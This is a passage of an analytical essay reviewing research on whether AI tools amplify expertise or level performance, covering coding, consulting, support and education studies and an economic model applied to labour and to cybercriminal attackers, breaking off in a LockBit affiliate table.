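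The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, that counts as hard evidence of success. A session that happens to go well may also make its user look more competent. The study is therefore better evidence of which behaviour accompanies success than of how much existing skill contributes to it. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable check.

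Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the finding that a coding agent helps experts more, rather than replacing their expertise, is reassuring to the people who buy it. That isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, but an outside group would need access to similar data to repeat the analysis. Even then, the transcripts wouldn't show whether anybody used the code afterwards.

### Choosing and using advice

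*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in Kenya that had a comparison group, which Anthropic's study lacks. The researchers gave a random selection of 640 entrepreneurs an AI business assistant that ran on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenues and profits, but they report that entrepreneurs who were already performing well gained just over 15%, while low performers did about 8% worse.

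If the low performers' loss is real, this is a crossover, an interaction that no change of scale can remove. It is also worse for weak users than the multiplier equation, in which they gain little but never lose. The two figures come from splitting the sample, so each is less certain than an average over the whole sample would be.

The high and low performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they put it into practice. If the assistant suggests both cutting prices and advertising, a shopkeeper has to judge which would bring in customers and which would only lose money. High performers may have had better judgement, but they may also have had more cash or staff to act on good advice. The accounts would look much the same whether the assistant multiplied the effect of expertise or of resources.

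Unskilled users can also fail to get most of what a model knows out of it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. When given the descriptions directly, language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a comparison group using whatever they normally would at home. The models alone judged urgency correctly in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

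Participants often left out details the model needed, and often failed to adopt its correct suggestions. These are failures of framing and checking, and some novices in biology tests have also scored below the model they were using. But the medical trial measured only how much of the model's performance ordinary users lose. It didn't include doctors using the same models, so we can't tell how much experts would have lost. Trials of office work have also often found that weaker workers gain most.

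### Knowledge of the subject or skill with AI

AI might multiply knowledge of the subject, skill at using AI, or both. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students through a data science course in spring 2025. The students ranged from computer scientists to people with backgrounds in music and journalism, and they did their homework in software with Google's Gemini model built in. Students with more technical experience got higher grades, but those who rated themselves as more experienced with language models, or as better communicators, did not.

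This may be because of how the students used the AI. In logs of their work, more technically experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the AI to improve their plans, while novices relied on it more to get past immediate problems such as error messages. A language model labelled these behaviours, and one of the researchers checked a tenth of the labels and found 75% correct. Prompts improved after a 90-minute demonstration and further practice, but the researchers think learning to evaluate the output probably takes guided practice and feedback. If so, novices could learn to write good prompts fairly quickly, but would be much slower to learn the other skill that multiplies what the tool does, checking its output.

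Every student could use AI for the homework, so the experienced students' higher grades don't show that AI increased their advantage. An earlier exercise compared work with and without AI, allowing about 15 minutes per task. Experienced students did significantly better than novices when neither group used AI, but the difference was no longer significant when both did. This hints at levelling under time pressure, but comparing the two significance results doesn't test whether the gap changed.

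*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial that found nearly the opposite about which skill matters. Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 on the final exam, against 0.48 for the others. The gain didn't detectably differ with students' grades or prior knowledge, but it was larger for students who were better at prompting an AI system and filtering its answers.

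In this study, AI seems to have multiplied skill in using AI rather than expertise in the subject. Novices benefited more than advanced students, but only if they had that skill. The evidence has two weaknesses. The paper describes the measure of AI skill as a self-assessment in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. The exam was also about language models, so people who were good at using them may already have known more about the subject.

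The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Using a chatbot often doesn't necessarily make someone good at questioning its answers, so self-rated experience in the data science course could easily have missed the skill Anand and Idan had in mind. Their students also had to learn from explanations, while the data science students had to produce a working analysis. Technical knowledge probably helps more with spotting a faulty analysis than with asking a good question about an unfamiliar topic.

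Anand and Idan also gave some of the novices in the ChatGPT group an ordered list of essential topics to study. These novices averaged 0.45 on the final exam, compared with 0.38 for novices who used ChatGPT without the list. The difference wasn't significant at the usual threshold, but it seemed largest among students with little AI skill. An extra hour of study each day made no detectable difference. A written guide may therefore supply some of what a weak user lacks, which more time with the tool does not.

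### Experts who finished less

Whether experts do better can depend on how success is defined. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who had 30 minutes to complete a data science exercise with an AI agent. A large company had previously used the exercise to assess job applicants. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to devise a reasonable substitute for that information.

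Left to itself, the agent constructed the stand-in from the same variables that it then used to make predictions. This was a serious mistake because the model was in effect predicting its own inputs, which made its reported accuracy of around 90% or more meaningless. Of the fifteen participants who got as far as building a model, eleven, including four experts, submitted one with this flaw without noticing it.

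Experts more often explored the data first, broke the problem into parts and questioned what the agent produced. They understood their own work better, scoring 51% on questions about it against 22% for novices, and their notebooks (documents that combine code and explanation) were somewhat more valid. But novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average. The four people who reviewed the agent's work most critically were all experts, and their notebooks averaged 16% complete. One novice designer pasted the whole brief into the agent, sent one follow-up message and submitted a notebook that met every completeness requirement, but he scored zero on the questions about how it worked.

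All four mechanisms of the multiplier were visible in this study, but within half an hour their net effect was to reduce how much work the experts finished. A longer deadline might have reversed that. The result also reveals a weakness in measures like Anthropic's, because code that runs and reports high accuracy could pass for a success in a transcript. Novices would have looked more successful than experts if judged on completing the notebook, but less successful if judged on producing a sound analysis.

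Expertise didn't guarantee careful checking either. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but graders didn't rate that work more highly. The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise, so Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

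### Experienced developers who became slower

The best-known evidence against a general multiplier comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

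Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers were highly skilled, so if AI multiplied expertise, it should have helped them a great deal. Developers in the second half of the trial also rated how familiar they were with each kind of task before starting it, and AI slowed them more on the familiar tasks, which is the reverse of what a multiplier model predicts. Becker and colleagues consider this evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups. Inexperience with the Cursor editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because developers who had used it before were slowed by a similar amount.

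The developers checked the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, three-quarters said they read every line, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code an older version of the software still relied on. The AI lacked this tacit knowledge, and explaining it took effort.

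Using AI saves time only if requesting and checking the work takes less time than doing it. A developer who could write a function in ten minutes loses a minute if the request takes three minutes and checking takes eight. If the function would have taken an hour because it involved an unfamiliar tool, the developer saves 49 minutes. One developer in the trial, who was using a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

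Expertise therefore makes people better at judging the AI's work, but it also makes them faster without the AI, which leaves less time to save. The largest gains may go to people who know enough to recognise a good answer but would be slow to produce one themselves. This could explain both the flattening in Anthropic's data and the slowdown among METR's developers.

The trial also used early-2025 models, and METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for ten developers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so AI may have had no effect on either group's times.

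METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI helped most, which would include skilled users of agents if they are the ones who gain most.

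Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI makes it tempting to do quick jobs that matter less. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger increases, but METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold increase or more. In the two cases where METR could inspect the work, it was confident that they had exaggerated.

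METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also had no control group. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the paper compares this with the time the person actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times, which the paper treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. That is nearly a ninefold spread within one organisation, but it doesn't show how much each person's skill contributed, because the comparison was with a generic engineer rather than the same person working unaided.

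## When AI help narrows the gap between weak and strong performers

Early trials of office work mostly found that AI helped the weakest workers most, which is the opposite of a multiplier. The usual explanation is that a language model has learned from the work of many people, including highly skilled ones, and its suggestions spread the skilled workers' habits to everyone else. For example, a new helpdesk worker may not know that a customer whose software "just stopped working" has often changed a password. A suggestion to check the password could save the new worker twenty minutes, but an experienced colleague would have checked it anyway.

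AI help can even make strong workers perform worse. The levelling equation assumes that people who are better than the AI ignore it, but they may not know they are better, and accepting a suggestion takes less effort than overruling it. If a worker who scores 90 on her own gives one-fifth weight to suggestions from an AI that scores 75, her score drops to 87.

### Support agents, writers and consultants

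In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and its developers had trained it on past chats, with particular emphasis on those of the best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the rate for the most experienced and skilled agents hardly changed. In the 2025 version of the study, the top agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly, as one would expect if they sometimes accepted suggestions that were worse than their own ideas.

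Noy and Zhang (2023) ran a randomised trial in which 453 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks typical of their occupations. Everyone did the first task without AI, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the graders' scores by 18%. It also halved the gap between good and bad writers, according to the business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. That would put *b*, the share of the distance between a user's level and the AI's that the user makes up, at about a half.

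The same newsletter describes a study of law students by Choi and Schwarcz. With GPT-4, students near the bottom of the class caught up with those at the top, who did slightly worse than they had without it. If that decline is real, the result is the reverse of the one among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, where strong performers gained and weak ones did worse. AI therefore doesn't always level performance or always multiply expertise.

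The best-known of these trials took place in 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). Each consultant first did a task without AI, which measured their skill, and then a similar task under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training in how to prompt it.

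For 385 of the consultants, the main task was to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. It had 18 parts, from brainstorming to writing a press release, and the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other 373 had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
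| New shoe: average quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| New shoe: spread of quality scores (standard deviation) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| New shoe: share of parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

### How much of the gap did AI close?

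On the shoe task, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those in the top half by 17%. One Useful Thing, whose author worked on the study, reports that the gap between the two halves shrank from 22% to 4%. The bottom half also gained about twice as many points as the top half, so its larger gain doesn't depend on using percentages.

However, these figures probably exaggerate the levelling, because they compare each half's score with AI to its own earlier score without AI. Some people end up in the bottom half of a test because they are having a bad day, and they tend to do better next time with or without AI. Among all 385 consultants, each extra point on the first task went with only 0.17 extra points on the second, after allowing for who had AI, so chance or differences between the tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. A good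 part of the gap would therefore probably have closed anyway. Finding out how much would require knowing how far the gap shrank among the consultants who had no AI.

As the table shows, the quality scores of the consultants' work were more spread out in both AI groups than in the group without AI, whereas levelling alone should have narrowed the spread. AI may have made old differences in skill matter less while creating new differences in how well people used it. Mollick suggested something like this when the study first came out, and speculated that a few people with a gift for working with AI might gain far more than everyone else.

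"Low-skilled" is also a relative term in this trial. BCG hires about 1% of applicants, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that even the bottom half of participants would seem extremely skilled in most workplaces. The trial measured how AI affected differences among highly educated professionals, not whether it could bring a beginner up to their level.

### Levelling downwards

In the business case, consultants had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI usually noticed these details. Those with GPT-4 were 14 percentage points less likely than this group to reach the correct answer, and those who had also received the training were 24 points less likely. The training may have encouraged people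 to rely on the AI, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

Levelling lowered performance here because the AI was worse than its users. The same consultants would have benefited from GPT-4 in the other half of the experiment, and they had no easy way to tell which kind of task they had been given. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged technological frontier".

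The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result can't show how common such tasks are. They also used an April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well solve that case. As models improve, fewer people will be better than the AI at any given task, so experts who gained little in 2023 might gain a good deal now. Users may also trust a model more after it has been right many times, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

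### What later studies add

Research from 2025 and 2026 has found levelling again, but often alongside signs that expertise still helps. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that AI tends to help creativity most among people who are less creative or know less about the field. It also cites a 2025 study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI most encouraged people without managerial experience or advanced business education to start businesses. The review's explanation is that beginners have more room to improve, while experts have established routines that AI can disrupt. But it also cites evidence that more competent entrepreneurs learned more from using AI and applied more of what they learned.

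Comparing the same person's experience in two fields can separate expertise from other differences between people. In interviews for *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers said that AI helped them most where they knew least. One found little new in its answers about operations management, her main field, but found its answers about labour economics educational. These are self-reports, though, and people new to a field are less likely to notice wrong answers, so she might have had the same impression even if the labour economics had been full of mistakes.

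### The limit for distant outsiders

If AI brings weak performers up to its own level, they could still fall short of an expert who is better than the AI. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI could help people with work outside their own occupation. They worked with IG Group, a financial trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026), the participants were 12 of these analysts, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI tool built for the purpose, and asked everyone to outline and then write an article.

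With AI, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality, averaging 4.12 out of 5 for the analysts, 4.18 for the marketers and 4.05 for the technologists. On the finished articles, the marketers scored about the same as the analysts (3.92 against 3.96), but the technologists averaged 3.42.

Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, thinks the marketers knew enough to find the information they were missing and use it well, while the technologists either didn't understand enough or couldn't use the information. He thinks outlines were easier for the technologists because an outline follows a template, whereas an article leaves far more to the writer's judgement.

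Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops narrowing the gap a "GenAI wall". The wall may reflect the quality of the AI's own output, if the technologists could only pass on what the tool gave them while the marketers and analysts could improve it. A better model would then let the technologists produce better work, and might remove the wall for this task, without teaching them anything about writing.

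The trial was small and split each occupation between people with AI and people without it, so only a handful of analysts can have used the tool. The groups may also have differed in more than knowledge, since a software developer may care less than a marketer about how an investment article reads. The technologists' failure is easy to overstate, because their articles scored within 14% of the experts' and AI cut the average writing time across all participants from 87 minutes to 22. But they were professionals who already worked for a financial company, and a complete outsider might have fallen further behind.

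### Does levelling depend on time pressure?

Another suggestion is that AI levels performance under time pressure but amplifies expertise when people have plenty of time. Ma and colleagues mention this idea in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* and attribute it to their earlier study of 36 students on a data science course.

In that study, experienced students' lead over novices was no longer significant when both groups used AI for 15-minute tasks. But more experienced students still tended to get higher grades on homework, where students had much more time. Ma and colleagues concluded that experienced students "seem to benefit more" from AI when they have enough time.

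The homework grades don't support this conclusion because there was no comparison group without AI. The homework also differed from the short tasks in its dataset as well as the time allowed, and students did it after a demonstration of how to work with AI.

It is still plausible that AI narrows the gap more when time is short. In 15 minutes, nobody can check much, so everyone may hand in roughly what the AI produced. With a week, an experienced student can find and fix the faults, while a novice may not know where to look. But the weaker support agents kept their gains from AI over months of work, so a long period of use doesn't automatically favour experts. The time people have for each piece of work may matter instead, and a support chat is always short.

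A proper test would vary skill, AI access and time limit in the same trial, and check whether the difference between novices' and experts' gains from AI changes with the deadline. That change is a difference between two interaction effects, so its standard error is twice that of a single interaction (8σ/√N instead of 4σ/√N), and the trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 13-point difference in gains would take about 1,560 people, so detecting a 13-point change in that difference would take over 6,000.

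### Better output from the same person

"Levelling" can refer to the quality of people's output, their competence, or their success at a threshold task. These don't always change together. Suppose a language student uses AI to translate a contract as well as a professional does. The two translations are equal in quality, but if the student would translate the next contract no better than before without AI, the student's competence hasn't changed. And if both translations contain the same error in the payment clause and the client rejects them, neither person has succeeded.

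Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI separates people's output from their competence because the machine now supplies part of the competence. An essay used to be fairly good evidence of what its writer could do, but with AI a novice and an expert can hand in similar essays, even though only the expert could defend hers or notice that a paragraph was wrong.

The clearest evidence he cites comes from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Those who could use a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse than the comparison group in a later test without AI, a loss that practice scores alone would not have revealed. A second tutor, which made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers, raised practice scores by 127% and avoided much of the later loss.

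The students might not notice either. Koch also describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in law school admissions tests. In the first experiment, those with AI scored about 3 points better but overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared, so a person's confidence became a poorer guide to their ability.

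Using AI can also improve people's own skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when technical faults made the support assistant unavailable, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. Dozens of times a week, the agents decided whether to use a suggestion and quickly saw how the customer reacted, which gave them much more practice and feedback than students get from copying an answer.

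At work, the effect on competence may take years to appear. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) said AI lets less experienced colleagues produce work quickly while skipping much of the hands-on practice that used to train them. One said AI might complete "60 to 70%" of a task but the remaining adjustments took expertise. If juniors no longer acquire that expertise, fewer people will be able to make those adjustments later, unless AI improves enough to make them itself.

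A user's own competence may hardly matter while the AI is available and right, but it becomes important when the AI is unavailable, refuses to help or makes a mistake. In the BCG business case, consultants who used GPT-4 were less likely to reach the correct answer. Yet graders who hadn't been told that answer rated arguments written with GPT-4 as more coherent than those written without it, even when the arguments were for wrong answers. A manager who judged the consultants by their writing would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the AI.

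Freelancers are another example of better output without more success. In GCDI's *How AI Is Changing What It Means to Learn*, a post on a City University of New York blog, a researcher describes low-skilled freelancers who used language models to write proposals for online jobs. Their proposals covered more subjects, used more sophisticated vocabulary and sounded more confident, yet the freelancers were "less likely to win contracts". Clients also rated their finished projects below those of higher-skilled freelancers who used the same tools. The post gives no figures or clear comparison group, so it can't show whether AI reduced the freelancers' chances or just failed to improve them.

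Clients may have seen through the polished proposals, but the freelancers could have lost out even if no client did. When all the proposals improve, clients learn less from them and may rely more on past ratings, which favour people who were already doing well. Because the number of contracts is limited, better proposals can also change who gets hired but can't get everyone hired, whereas everyone who meets the standard on a fixed-standard task succeeds.

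## When the AI supplies the knowledge, as an adviser or as an agent

A freelancer who wins a contract with an AI-written proposal still has to do the work. An AI adviser can tell him how to do it, while an agent might do it for him. The two can affect people very differently, even if they have the same knowledge.

Suppose the owner of a small shop wants to move its website to a new hosting company. A chat assistant's instructions help her only as far as she can follow them, and following them takes time. She can move only one website at a time this way, whereas someone who looks after the websites of forty shops could set forty agents to work on the same afternoon.

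Two economists have added AI to an existing model of how organisations share out knowledge and time. In their version, AI advisers tend to benefit people at one end of the skill range, while AI agents tend to benefit those at the other.

### Garicano's hierarchy of knowledge

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) studied how people should divide up knowledge when it is hard to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. He showed that a natural solution is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and specialists deal with the rest. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

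*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) extends a version of the model to AI. In that version, each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1. Each problem has a difficulty *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and which nobody knows in advance. A person solves a problem if *z* is greater than *x*, so someone with *z* = 0.6 solves 60% of the problems they meet. A problem is worth 1 if solved and 0 if not.

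A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each request takes *h* units of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. One unit is the time a worker spends on one problem. If the solver knows the answer, she tells the worker, who completes the job.

A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of problems, so *n* workers take up *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the solver's time. Setting this equal to 1 gives the number of workers she can support, *n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)).

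For example, suppose that *h* is 0.25 and each worker can solve 60% of problems alone. Helping one worker with the other 40% takes a tenth of the solver's time, so she can support ten workers. If she can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 9 out of every 10. The workers would have solved 6 of those without her, so her help adds 3, which is more than three times the 0.9 she would solve by herself in the same time.

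If the workers were at 0.8, they would ask for help half as often and she could support twenty. Better workers therefore let a solver apply her knowledge to more problems, and in a competitive market the best solvers end up with the best workers.

### Adding AI to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs treat AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents, all with the same knowledge, *z*_AI. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including working on problems itself and advising others. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice, because of technical limits or regulation.

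They assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some autonomous agents have to work alone. They also assume there are more problems than people and agents together have time for. An agent working alone solves a share *z*_AI of its problems, so competition sets the rent for an agent at *z*_AI. Advice-only systems can't work alone, so the surplus ones sit idle and their rent falls to zero.

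An AI agent gains nothing from advice from a copy of itself, because both get stuck on the same problems. The useful combinations are an AI helping human workers and a human expert helping AI workers.

In the first combination, a worker with an AI adviser solves a share *z*_AI of problems, however much he knows himself. If the adviser is free, the worker earns *z*_AI. If it is an autonomous agent that could have worked elsewhere, he pays his share of its rent, which leaves him with *z*_AI × (1 − *h*(1 − *z*)).

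In the second, an expert with knowledge *z* raises each agent's success rate from *z*_AI to *z* and keeps the difference, so she earns (*z* − *z*_AI)/(*h*(1 − *z*_AI)). If the ten workers in the earlier example were agents with a success rate of 0.6, renting them would cost 6 and the expert would keep the remaining 3.

### Who gains, and why

Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with a population whose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and with *h* equal to 0.5. Without AI, people below about 0.76 are workers and those above are solvers. AI is "basic" if its knowledge is like a worker's and "advanced" if it is like a solver's. The table gives the incomes that follow from their equations for the two levels of AI they use, 0.425 (basic) and 0.85 (advanced).

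| | Income of the least knowledgeable (*z* = 0) | Income of the most knowledgeable (*z* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

Advice-only AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them free help and doesn't compete with them for work. The most knowledgeable person loses in both advice-only cases here, because people who used to pay for expert help can now get some of it free. In other populations, experts may gain from advice-only AI, but they never gain more from it than from autonomous AI.

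Autonomous AI most benefits the people who know the most, because agents handle routine problems cheaply and leave experts free to work on hard ones.

Basic autonomous AI harms the least knowledgeable people because it leaves them with less knowledgeable helpers. In this example, a person at 0 used to get help from a solver at about 0.76. Once agents are available, the best solvers help the agents instead, and the same person gets help from a solver at about 0.53. The new solver charges less, but this offsets only part of the loss, and the person's income falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

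An advanced agent at 0.85 is a better adviser than the solver at 0.76 was, so the least knowledgeable person now gains, while experts still have plenty of agents to supervise. With these settings, that person starts to gain when the agents reach about 0.71, slightly before they count as advanced.

People who know as much as the agents always lose, because an agent is a perfect substitute for them. Those who gain are the least and the most knowledgeable. But if agents knew everything, the most knowledgeable people would lose too, because they would have no hard problems left to solve.

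Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because no computing power sits idle. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore reduce both inequality and output in this model.

### Does the evidence fit?

Ide and Talamàs think their distinction can reconcile two sets of findings. Weaker performers gained most in the trials with support agents, writers and consultants, which tested AI as an adviser. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, adds a study of taxi drivers in which AI cut the time they spent looking for passengers. Only the low-skilled drivers benefited, and the skill gap narrowed by 14%.

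Employment data give a different impression. Berger and colleagues, whom Ide and Talamàs cite, found that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared, while those for executives rose. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites payroll research in which early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The declines were much larger where AI mainly automated tasks than where it assisted people.

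This pattern matches the one that basic autonomous AI should produce, but only loosely. ChatGPT could do little except give advice when it appeared in late 2022, so autonomous agents can hardly have caused the early fall in job advertisements, unless employers were anticipating them. Hiring also falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

### One agent with two effects

The same agent can supply knowledge to a novice and multiply the work of an expert. Suppose again that *h* is 0.25, and that agents can solve 85% of problems. A novice who can solve only 10% alone gets 85% solved by handing his problems to an agent. An expert who can solve 90% can support about 27 agents, and together they solve 24 problems in the time she would have taken to solve an average of 0.9 alone.

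A trial could easily measure only one of these effects. If it gave each person a single problem, novices would rise from 10% to 85% and experts would stay at 90%, which looks like levelling. If it counted all the work people finished in a month with as many agents as they could supervise, experts would be far ahead of novices with one agent each.

This multiplier differs from the one in *m × s*, where doubling an expert's skill let her do tasks that nobody could do before. The expert with 27 agents solves more problems, but she still can't solve one with a difficulty of 0.95. If she misused them, agents at this level would let her cause more harm of the kinds she could already cause, but not kinds that were too difficult for her before.

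That conclusion depends on describing knowledge with one number, which rules out any gain from combining an expert and an agent that know different things. In another paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) give people and AI several dimensions of knowledge, with AI stronger in some and weaker in others. In their model, AI progress where it is already stronger always raises total labour income, while the effect of progress where it is weaker depends on how people and AI communicate. For misuse, the equivalent question is whether a specialist in one field can combine that expertise with the AI's knowledge of other fields.

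### Wages are a poor guide to attacks

The results about winners and losers concern incomes in a competitive market, but an attacker wants to complete a task, so some of those results change completely when applied to attackers.

Someone who knows nothing and rents ten agents at 0.6 can solve 6 problems, but the rent is also 6, so he earns nothing. An expert with the same agents earns 3. But if he only wants the problems solved, he is two-thirds as effective as the expert. With 27 agents at 0.85, he would solve about 23 problems and the expert 24. As agents improve, their owner's knowledge makes less difference to how many problems get solved, even though only the expert would earn anything in the labour market.

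The harm that basic agents do to the least knowledgeable workers doesn't apply to novice attackers either. Those workers lose income because agents compete with them and draw away the people who help them. Other people's agents don't make a novice attacker less able to attack. He might be worse off if skilled criminals stopped selling him help and ran agents themselves, but he could rent an agent too.

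The benefit of having many agents also depends on whether the attacker has a particular task in mind. In the model, problems arrive at random and a failed attempt wastes only time. This fits someone who sends out fraudulent emails and doesn't care who replies. He benefits from having many agents because he can move on from the hard cases. Someone who has to solve one problem with a difficulty of 0.9 gets nothing from a thousand agents at 0.85, because they all stop at the same point. Real agents vary more from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts might get further, but failed attempts can also alert the victim or the police.

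Ide and Talamàs also assume that a worker who receives the solution always manages to carry it out, which is the same as setting *b* to 1 in the levelling equation. Actual users can lose much of what the AI knows, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, and the loss could be greater when the solution requires practised manual skill. The model therefore probably overstates how much an adviser helps a novice, particularly in physical work. It is more realistic for an agent working inside a computer, because the agent carries out its own solution.

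For attackers who want money, the number of victims may matter more than the number of agents. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens if computing power outgrows the supply of problems worth solving. The rent for an autonomous agent then falls to zero, people who know less than the agent lose their jobs, and the profits go to whoever owns the scarce opportunities. The criminal equivalent would be thousands of people running the same cheap agent against the same potential victims and each making very little. A shortage of victims limits attackers less if they want to cause damage, because they don't need victims who can pay.

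### Renting expertise from other criminals

Before AI, novice attackers could already get other people's knowledge through cybercriminal markets for consulting and referrals. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, point out that markets for these services can produce the same hierarchy of knowledge as a firm.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how cybercrime services developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. Later, "skids" (script kiddies) used other people's tools. Criminals then began selling tools that were hard to operate, which created a second business in helping customers set them up. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems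 and selling the access, and others rent out networks of hijacked computers. The people who run some of the automated parts have almost no technical skill.

LockBit was a service of this kind. It supplied customers, called affiliates, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Investigators who infiltrated its systems could see how the affiliates had fared. The figures come from the UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024).

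| LockBit affiliates up to February 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the service | 194 |
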